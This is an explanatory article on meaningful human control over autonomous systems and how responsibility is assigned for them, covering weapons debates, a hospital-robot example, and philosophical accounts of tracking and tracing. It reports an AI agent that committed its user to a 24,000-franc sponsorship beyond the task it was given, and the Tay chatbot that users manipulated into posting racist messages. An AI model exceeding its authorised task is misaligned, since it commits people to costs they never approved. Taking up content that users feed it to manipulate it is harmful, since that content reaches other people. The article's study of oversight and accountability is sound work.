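# Meaningful human control over robots and autonomous systems in institutions

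## What meaningful human control means and where the phrase came from

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that lets people be properly responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, in a dispute about weapons that select their own targets, and philosophers have since extended it to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

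In an invented example, a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to patients' bedsides. A pharmacist checks each prescription and loads the doses into locked drawers. The robot picks its own route, steers round trolleys and visitors, reads the patient's wristband and unlocks the drawer. A nurse looks after the patients on the ward and can halt the robot with a button on its side. Hospital managers chose the robot and decided how many nurses work alongside it. A manufacturer built it and sends out software updates, and a regulator allowed its sale and can order it off the wards. After the robot has left the pharmacy with one patient's medicine, the pharmacist notices that the drug will react badly with another the patient takes, and cancels the order. The robot's software checks prescriptions only at loading, so it reads the right wristband and opens the drawer anyway,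 and the patient falls ill.

An institution is an organisation, or system of organisations, with roles, rules and a shared purpose. The hospital is one, and so is an army. A role is a position in an institution that gives whoever holds it duties, permissions and authority. The pharmacist may cancel an order, and so may the colleague who takes over the shift.

"Autonomous" is harder to define. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes it from "automatic". An automatic arm that paints cars follows a fixed sequence in a structured environment, while an autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts to what its sensors detect. In practice, one machine can be autonomous in some functions but not in others. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, give the example of a South Korean sentry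 gun that finds targets by itself but does not move, navigate or fire by itself. The hospital robot could likewise drive alone but wait for a nurse before opening a drawer. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Firlej and Taeihagh recommend spending less effort on defining the word and more on identifying where the human's role is changing.

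### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human's role by its position relative to the machine's "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. Human Rights Watch set out three positions for weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

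The nurse is in the loop if the drawer stays shut until the nurse confirms the dose. If the drawer opens by itself unless the nurse intervenes, the nurse is on the loop as a supervisor, someone assigned to watch an autonomous system and correct or stop it. If the robot makes its night round with nobody watching, everyone is out of the loop. Official terms do not always match these distinctions. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Department of Defense uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons that run unsupervised and for weapons that an operator can stop.

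Knowing that a person is in the loop isn't enough to know what they can do from there. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its supervision was so limited that the human on the loop was in effect out of it. It also described C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, the system's operator has half a second to use a veto, and few operators will challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment.

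### What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility for giving the patient the wrong drug can mean several things. Anything that helped cause the harm has causal responsibility, so the robot has some, as a loose floor tile would if the nurse had tripped on it. Responsibility can also mean a duty that comes with a role, which exists before anything goes wrong. The pharmacist has to check the drawers even on days when every dose is correct.

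Blame requires fault, meaning that someone acted badly or failed to act and had a fair chance to do better. The manufacturer's engineers, for example, may be at fault if they knew that orders change while the robot is on its way and left out a second check to save time. Answerability means owing others an explanation for what happened, whether or not one is to blame. The hospital's director may owe the family an explanation even if every member of staff followed the rules.

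The conditions under which a court can impose legal liability vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, observe that some forms, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A legislature can thus nearly always find somebody to pay compensation, but finding somebody to convict is harder. They expect that charges against people who lacked real control would be unfair and tend to fail in court. Writers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame seems called for but no one can fairly bear it.

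### How the phrase arose

Human Rights Watch published its call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not define an appropriate level or use the phrase "meaningful human control". Its engineering requirements included realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, interfaces that a trained operator can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

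The Department of Defense kept the wording when it reissued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2023. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that the new text kept significant loopholes and still did not apply to the CIA, the police or border agencies. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, as the think tank CSIS reports in *Defining Autonomy*.

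The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on the control of weapons. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compared two official British statements. A government minister had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. The Ministry of Defence, in a 2011 doctrine note, had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and thought that this could be entirely legal. The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission and that this alone is not enough, so it added the word "meaningful".

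What Article 36 wanted was meaningful human control *over individual attacks*, and it named three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason why an object came up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

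A single authorisation for a string of attacks would fail if each of them needed fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noted that people were increasingly using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so it could refer to control over a weapon system, over the system's critical functions, or over each attack. These are different demands, because a commander who can switch a system off has some control over it but may know nothing about the attack it is making.

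By 2015 the phrase had become a major theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition the phrase risked being only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They found that some supporters treated it as a design principle to help people comply with the existing laws of war, while others wanted a new legal requirement that a weapon could fail even if it complied with those laws.

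Horowitz and Scharre based their account of meaningful human control on how armed forces already control their weapons, and they objected to more demanding proposals. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people firing catapults never had that awareness and that a thrown stone can't be called back. At least 30 countries already had defences that fired at incoming missiles and rockets under an operator's supervision, without the operator triggering each shot.

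Their own definition has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators are trained, so that they have effective control over it. The last component goes beyond Article 36's list and means that part of the control is established before the weapon is used. However, because the standard is derived from current practice, it will seldom give grounds for criticizing that practice. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) left how far current practice should set expectations for the future as one of the questions for negotiation.

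Many transport planners began by hoping to do without human control of vehicles, whereas soldiers and diplomats feared losing human control of weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh compare the Pentagon's directive with guidance from the US Department of Transportation, which by 2018 no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs human control, while some American states required human control by law, for instance by requiring a safety driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea of meaningful human control to self-driving cars. They cite a 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for sky, and the driver died.

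The concern has since spread to medicine and public administration, where the machine is often a program that makes recommendations. A doctor who countersigns whatever the software flags, or an official who signs off a computer's list of suspect benefit claims, has the formal power to refuse but may not control the outcome. Article 36 raised the same issue with the Ministry of Defence.

### Why presence is not control

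Horowitz and Scharre describe a person sitting in a room who presses a button each time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person is in the loop by the usual definitions, but Horowitz and Scharre call human control over the weapon "far from meaningful". Roff and Moyes base the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that pressing a button in this way is not meaningful control, and the second is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.

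American delegates at the UN talks used the same example of an operator who merely presses a button to defend their own wording. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, they argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if he or she only approves its recommendations by reflex. Both camps therefore agree that something is missing in this case, and part of their disagreement is over what to call it. They also disagree on substance, since the delegates added that people can implement judgment through automation, which leaves room for weapons that no one directs at the moment of firing.

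Suppose a robot stops at patients' beds forty times a shift. Each time, a light comes on, a nurse taps "approve" and a drawer opens. Several things may be wrong with this arrangement, and they call for different remedies.

The nurse may lack information, because the screen shows a drawer number but not that the pharmacist has cancelled the order. The nurse may also lack options, because they can only approve or leave the robot standing there, and cannot query the dose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the related point that a person can have considerable influence over some parts of a process but none over the parts that matter more morally. In the invented case, the decision that mattered was to check prescriptions only at loading, which the manufacturer made before the robot arrived.

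A controller may also lack the ability to control the system. Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) collects three such failings from earlier writers: the controller does not understand how the system works, trusts it too much, or is not aware enough of the situation in which it is operating. Training might fix the first. It is less clear that training fixes the second, since a nurse who has seen a robot make a thousand correct deliveries has some reason to trust it.

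Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that military targeting with AI may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

A person can rely on machines and still have meaningful control. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows of it only through sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. Extra time helps little without the relevant information. A nurse who has ten seconds and can see the current prescription is better placed to decide than one who has ten minutes but only a drawer number.

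The phrase gained agreement before its meaning was settled. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that its details were left open to encourage discussion and agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, report that states endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but agreed on nothing further. This vagueness is useful to diplomats, but it does not help an engineer decide whether the robot should check the prescription again at the bedside, or a manager decide how many nurses the ward needs.

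Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their account to fill that gap, and they propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and knows that others may hold them to account.

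## Why robots in institutions are treated as instruments

Under the tracking and tracing conditions, the relevant reasons and responsibility belong to people. This assumes that the hospital robot is an instrument, meaning something a responsible agent uses for a purpose, under norms of care that bind its makers and users. The philosopher Seumas Miller argued against seeing the robot as a junior colleague that shares the work and perhaps the blame. He did so briefly in *Robots, Institutional Roles and Collective Ends* (2023) and at length in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025).

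Miller argues that institutions exist to provide collective goods, and that anyone who holds a role in one must both help decide its ends and make moral judgments that no rule settles. Miller holds that robots can do neither, and concludes that they may perform only specialised tasks, in bounded settings, under close human control.

### What a role in an institution requires

Miller starts from needs such as food, security and healthcare. Unlike wants, needs are objective and limited, and going without them harms people. A community therefore has a shared moral duty to meet them, and modern societies do this mainly through institutions. The duties and powers of an institution's staff come partly from the good it provides. A police officer may arrest a suspect because arrests help keep the community safe, though independent principles, such as the ban on taking innocent life, limit what the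 officer may do.

Technology is a means to these goods. If robots can disarm mines, an army may have a duty to supply the robots, and its soldiers may have a duty to use them. Other moral considerations can override these duties. Miller would count the use of a drone as wrong if no human operator decided whether to fire, even if the drone killed enemy fighters efficiently.

Moving and storing furniture in a warehouse is a merely organisational role, which a robot could in principle fill. The roles of doctor, teacher and police officer are institutional, because moral rights and duties partly define them. In the invented hospital, the pharmacist's power to cancel an order is also institutional, since it exists to protect patients.

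Institutional roles also involve authority. When a ward manager gives a nurse an instruction, the manager exercises a right, and the nurse has a duty to follow it or, sometimes, to refuse. Pressing a robot's stop button merely causes the robot to halt. Miller argues that people can have causal control over a robot but no authority over it, and that it therefore cannot hold an institutional role in any deep sense.

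People program a robot's ultimate function into it, and the robot selects only the means. Most nurses did not choose their hospital's purpose either, but Miller argues that people in institutions still help determine its ends. Those ends are vague until people at many levels specify them, and they have to keep doing so as circumstances change. For example, "winning the war" could have meant several things in 1945. President Truman decided to win it by dropping atomic bombs, and that decision drew on further judgments by planners, scientists and aircrews. Nothing like it had been done before, so no system trained on past cases could have predicted it in detail.

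This is a good reason to keep robots out of posts where people decide what an institution is for, but a weaker reason to keep them off a medicine round, which happens several times a day in much the same way. For ordinary roles, the argument must rest mostly on moral judgment.

Here Miller holds that robots cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, so engineers can give them only physical stand-ins. A rule against killing innocent people becomes a rule against firing at bipeds who carry no rifle and wear no uniform. He sees five difficulties with this:

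- Stand-ins fail when people hide what they are. Spies and terrorists are too few for a learning system to find a reliable pattern, and they can change their habits once they know the pattern.
- Moral considerations compete, often in situations that will not recur, and no clear rule says which should prevail.
- Moral principles depend on one another. Soldiers must not expose civilians to unnecessary risk, but which risks are unnecessary depends on what the military aim requires.
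- A precise rule fits a closed-off situation such as one firefight, while something happening elsewhere in the war may override it.
- The same principle asks for different things in different settings. Proportionate force means one thing for police in peacetime and another for soldiers in battle.

The hospital robot also relies on a proxy. It opens the drawer when the wristband matches the loaded order. A match usually means that the drug is right for the patient, but not when the order has been cancelled. The manufacturer could fix this fault by adding a second check at the bedside, but cases that nobody anticipated are harder to handle. A nurse who finds a patient unusually drowsy may hold back a correctly prescribed sedative and call a doctor, even if no one has written a rule for that situation.

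Miller also argues that robots would not care about anyone even if they had better sensors. He considers care, a mixture of moral belief, intention and emotion, to be part of acting morally. Following Kant, he distinguishes complying with a rule against killing from complying *because* killing is wrong, and holds that a robot can do only the first.

### Whether a robot and its supervisor act together

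The best reason for the colleague view is that people and robots do things side by side. Miller analyses joint action using the example of two people lifting a piano onto a truck. Each lifts intentionally, and only if the other does. Both have the same end, getting the piano onto the truck, and each correctly believes all this of the other. Neither could achieve that end alone, so each has it only if the other does. Two soldiers who fire at the same drone share an end but do not act jointly in this sense, because either could destroy the drone alone.

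Two robots could lift the same piano and adjust to each other's movements, with neither directing the other. Miller calls this a "joint doing". People who lift a piano have an end, whereas the robots have only a programmed function. A person and a robot can also lift the piano together, and the lift then achieves the person's end and fulfils the robot's function. But Miller denies that a robot can take part in morally significant joint actions, such as caring for the sick, because it cannot recognise what is morally at stake. It therefore bears no individual or collective responsibility, and only its operators, designers and owners can answer for what it does.

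Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion about responsibility through the colleague view. He ranks kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency, because it pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. An agent that also follows rules has principled agency. An agent has supervised agency if some authority watches it and can stop it or take over. Responsible agency also requires the ability to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing one's conduct.

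Nyholm places self-driving cars at the supervised level, then asks who started the activity. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and oversees the work, the two are collaborating, even if the child does nearly all of it. A self-driving car does not choose to go to the grocery shop, so it collaborates with the people whose goals it serves.

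Nyholm's main comparison is with a bank robbery that an adult plans and supervises while a child holds the gun and does most of the work. They act together, but the adult is responsible. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to two kinds of automated driving, which the philosopher Sebastian Köhler later named Driver and Company. In Driver, a person in the car supervises the autopilot and would take over if necessary, so that person is responsible. In Company, the car's makers monitor its performance and update it so that it drives as they think it should, and responsibility falls mainly on the engineers.

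Both cases are based on real crashes from 2016. Google accepted some of the responsibility after one of its test cars hit a bus. After the fatal crash with the white truck, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

Many cars fit both descriptions because an owner sets the destination and a company determines how the car drives. Nyholm leaves these cases open and asks who can start, stop or take over the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and roles also matter. De Jong (2019) replied in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that identifying the key people still leaves it unclear how to divide responsibility among them.

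Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that these cars have supervised agency and that the humans are responsible, but denies that the two parties act together. Two people who go for a walk together differ from two who happen to walk side by side, and most philosophers explain the difference by a shared intention. Some accounts of shared intention rule machines out from the start. Margaret Gilbert's requires the parties to take on obligations to each other, and John Searle's treats such intentions as a basic biological phenomenon. Köhler therefore uses Michael Bratman's account, which is the most favourable to Nyholm. On that account, Anna and Ben share an intention to do something if and only if three conditions hold:

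1. Anna intends that they do it, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both these intentions and in accordance with them, through detailed plans that fit together.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

In Driver, the car may have the goal of reaching an address, while the passenger intends to use the car to get home. The car can do everything anyone wants from it without either of them intending that *they* drive home. The first condition then fails, and the other two fail with it. The same is true of Company. Adding a chain of command does not help, because the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's version of the account for groups with a boss still requires a shared intention and a subordinate who adopts the boss's orders.

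This reply shows that supervision is not enough for joint action. It doesn't rule out machines that act jointly, and Köhler leaves that possibility open. Nyholm could also say that he meant something looser by "collaboration", such as carrying out another's goal under their watch, as a guide dog does. But then it is unclear why theories of joint responsibility, which philosophers developed for people with shared intentions, should apply to the car. The two views also differ less in practice than their labels suggest, since, as Köhler points out, the questions Nyholm lists are just what an investigator would ask about an instrument.

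Recent AI agents look more like partners than a car does because they break a user's goal into steps, carry them out, adjust to feedback and keep track of the task over time. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) calls the result a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Such systems imitate several marks of cooperation without having any "we" intentions, and users who mistake this for real cooperation relax their oversight. In a case reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

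Yao uses the term "pure tool" only for things that a person directs step by step, so this agent is not one. The legal question is then where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. California's AB 316 already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from offering the system's autonomy alone as a defence.

### What the norms for instruments ask

An instrument in Köhler's sense can act by itself. People use horses to travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to keep down mice, and none of these animals can bear moral responsibility. When a police dog bites a bystander, people look at who trained it, supplied it and let it off the lead. Köhler proposes treating autonomous machines in the same way.

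Miller denies that robots have beliefs or intentions, while Köhler grants them both, in the thin sense that they have internal states which represent their surroundings and drive them towards goals. Calling a robot an instrument therefore does not require a theory of machine minds. Köhler argues that whether the instrument is an agent makes no difference to the responsibility of the person who uses it. If a dog and a randomly behaving device each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, choosing one is no more excusable than choosing the other.

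The norms for working animals, carried over to machines, ask different things of different people:

- Makers must train and test the system well enough for its intended job, give the user a reasonable degree of control, and build in protection against harm they can expect.
- Sellers must check that the makers have done this, tell buyers about the risks, and see to it that the users have proper training.
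- Users must know the risks, use the system only for work it is fit for, avoid changes that make it more dangerous, and protect bystanders.

Köhler thinks the norms for machines should be stricter than those for animals, because designers have more control over a machine's make-up than breeders have over a dog's, and users can judge a machine's risks better.

If, in the invented case, the manufacturer tested the robot only on wards where orders never changed during a delivery, it failed to test the robot for its actual job. If it knew of the weakness but the sales staff left it out of the manual, the seller's duty to warn applies. If the manual said plainly that the robot checks prescriptions only at loading, the next party to examine is the hospital, whose managers should have arranged for the pharmacy to ring the ward after a cancellation. The nurse is less responsible, having had neither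 the warning nor the current prescription. More than one party may have failed, and the norms provide no way to weigh one failure against another, so de Jong's complaint about Nyholm also applies here.

Köhler distinguishes two situations in reply to the common objection that nobody can be responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody can predict it. In the first, prediction is impossible, as with the moves of a chess program that plays better than any human. If no harm can result, the question of blame does not come up. If harm can result, the unpredictability is a reason to blame the user, since sending out an armed robot whose behaviour no one can foresee is reckless. In the second, the machine is reliable but nobody can rule out a rare failure, as is also true of a well-trained dog. Those who knowingly took the risk may be responsible, depending on how large it was, how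 bad the outcome could be and whether others had met their own duties. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the result an accident for which no one is to blame. Writers who believe in responsibility gaps would dispute this.

### Learning machines and social machines

Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, doubts that the idea of a tool covers autonomous systems. He borrows Marx's distinction between a tool, which a worker uses, and a machine, which takes the worker's place. A self-driving system replaces the driver but leaves the rest of the car much the same. In February 2016, the American road safety agency told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the vehicle's legal driver, since no occupant could drive the vehicle.

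This shows that machines can do tasks that people in roles used to do, but taking over a person's tasks doesn't mean taking over the person's duties. When a guard dog replaces a night watchman, for example, the dog's owner still answers for it. The agency's letter also leaves open who is to blame for a crash, because the agency was interpreting what "driver" means in safety rules.

Gunkel takes his examples of learning machines from 2016. An engineer behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, said the team had no idea what moves it would make. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it online and was posting racist messages within a day. Microsoft first blamed a coordinated attack by users, then apologised for failing to anticipate it. Gunkel finds the apology unsatisfying because the company took responsibility only for its lack of foresight, not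 for the messages themselves. On the instrument view, though, the lack of foresight is the right thing to take responsibility for. Microsoft released a system that would imitate strangers and did not protect it well enough against malicious ones. Its fault is like that of an owner who fails to restrain a dog that then bites someone.

Social robots raise a different difficulty. The makers of Jibo, a talking household robot announced in 2014, advertised it as something between a possession and a family member. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named and promoted their Packbots, small military ground robots, and some risked their lives to protect them. Gunkel worries that treating such robots as mere things may coarsen people, as Kant thought cruelty to animals does. He does not say that the robots are moral agents or that anyone can wrong them.

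That concern is about how people should treat robots, and it could be sound even if only people are ever responsible for what robots do. But attachment does bear on responsibility, because it creates risks. If an army issues robots that its soldiers will risk their lives for, it should train the soldiers not to do so.

Gunkel also sees a practical drawback. Developers may hold back learning systems if they must answer for whatever those systems do. He allows that this caution might be good, as it is when testing medicines. The alternatives also have drawbacks. When responsibility is spread across a network of people and machines, everyone involved can blame someone or something else.

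### Whether the argument depends on today's machines

Miller restricts his argument to existing robots because, he argues, no evidence can yet settle what future ones will do. But his premise about moral judgment contains at least two claims, which could become outdated at different rates. The first is that machines cannot identify what matters morally in a situation, except through crude proxies. The second is that they cannot care about what matters morally or answer for what they do.

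Researchers have been testing large language models, the programs behind current chatbots, on the first of these. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, hid the morally relevant features of new scenarios among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than humans at finding them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which reports more encouraging results, added distracting material to moral cases and checked whether models named the same relevant features as before. The test measures consistency, so a model that overlooked the same feature both times would not lose marks for it.

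Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark in which philosophers had written marking schemes for moral dilemmas. When three leading models discussed 100 of the cases freely, they scored between 68 and 72 per cent against those schemes. When asked to write marking schemes themselves, the same models covered 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, but scored below 60 per cent in free discussion. The small gap between the larger and smaller models suggests that writing a marking scheme depends mainly on knowing which considerations might apply. Zhu and Lazar distinguish this knowledge from the ability to organise it into a reasonable answer.

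Written dilemmas also differ greatly from situations on a hospital ward. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which models that interpret video were far worse than humans at understanding what physical and social situations require. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a machine can respond to innocence only by checking for a rifle and a uniform.

The claim about caring is harder to test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the distinction between moral performance, giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, giving them for the right reasons. A model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitment behind it. Better scores on dilemmas would not settle whether it has such a commitment, and they would not address Miller's points about emotion or consciousness.

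If machines became good at recognizing what matters morally and nothing else changed, the case for confining them to narrow tasks would weaken, and a hospital might reasonably let a robot withhold a dose on its own assessment. The robot would still be an instrument on Köhler's account, which assumes only that machines cannot bear responsibility. A police dog is also an instrument, even though it makes distinctions that its handler did not spell out.

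If a machine could also act for moral reasons and answer for its conduct, the conclusion that it should be treated as an instrument would fail. Köhler says we should then think about its responsibility as we do about an ordinary adult's. It could hold a role and come under authority, and using it merely as an instrument might wrong it. The people around it would still bear some responsibility, just as a ward manager remains responsible for supervising nurses who are responsible adults.

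For the machines that institutions use now, the instrument view directs an inquiry towards makers, sellers, owners and users, but it does not show that any of them had control. Miller writes that robots "are, or ought to be" instruments under human control, which allows that some are not. A hospital may lack control over a robot it bought and uses if the stop button is broken and nobody on the ward understands the software. Nyholm limits his analysis to machines that people can at least stop or update, and accepts that there may be real responsibility gaps with other machines. Köhler requires makers to give users "reasonable" control, but leaves the details to later work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is an attempt to specify part of what such control involves.

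## How a system tracks human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions and extend it to actions that people carry out through machines. The theory comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call the control that makes a person responsible for an action "guidance control". A person has guidance control when the process that leads to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. The tracking condition comes from the requirement that the process respond to reasons, and the tracing condition from the requirement that it be the person's own.

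### Responding to reasons

Suppose a person with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help, and going out would carry no serious risk. The agoraphobic person accepts that there is a strong reason to go, but the phobia makes acting on it extremely difficult. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the process that determines what this person does is not responsive enough to moral reasons. Strong drugs and some brain injuries can excuse people for the same reason.

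Fischer and Ravizza test the process that actually produced the action, which doesn't require asking whether the person could have done something else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Unknown to him, a demon will make him keep playing if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa can't do otherwise, but the demon never steps in, so Zappa is playing for his own reasons. To test the process behind his playing, we imagine that the demon is gone and that Jimi Hendrix asks Zappa to pick up a guitar instead. If Zappa would do so, the process that moved him in the real case responds to reasons.

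Likewise, someone watching the hospital robot deliver a correct dose cannot tell whether its software has a check that would have kept the drawer shut if the pharmacist had cancelled the order.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Incompatibilists deny this, some because they believe people have a special power to act independently of such causes, and others because they believe nobody is ever responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't try to settle the debate, but they explain why a compatibilist theory suits their purpose. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, handing a decision to a machine might remove responsibility whatever the machine was like. If nobody were ever responsible, there would be no responsibility for control to preserve. Older compatibilists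 such as Hobbes required only that an action result from the person's own desires and character. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the capacity for rational control, which a person can lack even when they cause something intentionally.

Critics object that a manipulator could give someone a process that responds to reasons, and that this person would not be free. They argue that if ordinary causes are no different from manipulation, nobody is free. But this objection applies equally to a nurse who hands out pills by hand and one who works beside a robot. It also leaves room for a more limited use of the theory, since incompatibilists can accept responsiveness to reasons as one requirement among others, as Coates and Swenson (2012) point out in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*.

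Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine, its operators and the interfaces between them as parts of the process through which people act. On their view, we can ask whether the hospital's whole medicine round, from prescription to open drawer, responds to reasons.

### Nozick's conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge to explain what responding to human reasons means. They adapt an example in which a viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge,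 because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

Nozick therefore required a belief to vary with the truth. He also required the method of forming the belief to stay the same across the cases compared. *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) explains why. A grandmother sees her grandson running about and knows that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. She still has knowledge in the actual case because her method is *looking at him*, which would have revealed an illness.

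Let P be a statement of fact, M(P) the statement that method M indicates P, and ¬ "not". The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so". When people use M to find out whether P, M tracks P if both of these hold:

- ¬P □→ ¬M(P): if P were false, M would not indicate P.
- P □→ M(P): if P were true, M would indicate P.

The conditional with the box is about what would happen if the pharmacist did cancel the order. It differs from the conditional in elementary logic, where "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On that reading, "if the pharmacist cancels the order, the drawer stays shut" would be true of any robot on any day without cancellations.

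In the invented case, let P be "this patient has a current order for this dose", and let M be the robot's comparison of the wristband with the order it loaded. The second conditional holds because the robot finds a match when the order is current, but the first fails because the robot still finds a match after the order is cancelled.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to both the facts of a situation and human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a planned attack. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour. If the people there were instead young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons might differ, and the system's behaviour should differ accordingly.

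A system can meet either requirement without the other. If the hospital robot displayed "order cancelled" on its screen and opened the drawer anyway, it would track the fact but not the reason, much as the agoraphobe sees why they should go out but stays inside. If it withheld every dose listed as cancelled in a day-old database, it would apply the right rule to outdated information. Reasons can also change while the facts at the bedside stay the same. If the hospital decided that a nurse must be present for every dose of a certain painkiller, a robot that tracked the hospital's reasons would have to start waiting for the nurse.

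Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can meet the condition without any general capacity for moral understanding, so the robot doesn't need to understand why a wrong dose is bad. It could therefore pass this test even if Miller is right that robots can't care about patients.

They add that the responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable. Barrington describes a medical test that strong evidence has discredited but that is, by coincidence, highly accurate. A patient who trusts it has a belief that tracks the truth, but no good grounds for that belief. A hospital that bought an untested robot and happened to get a good one would likewise have no good grounds for trusting it.

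Control also depends on what the staff know. In another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a fuel gauge always reads 10 per cent too high. Only a crew that knows this can use it to tell how much fuel is left. An institution could therefore lose control when experienced staff leave without telling their replacements such things, even though the machine hasn't changed.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

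Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the tracking condition with a program that sorted photographs of wolves from those of huskies. They say it classified new pictures "unfailingly" until someone noticed that it was responding to snow. But in the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained the classifier badly to find out whether people would notice.

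The program was trained on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning were then shown ten of its answers. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

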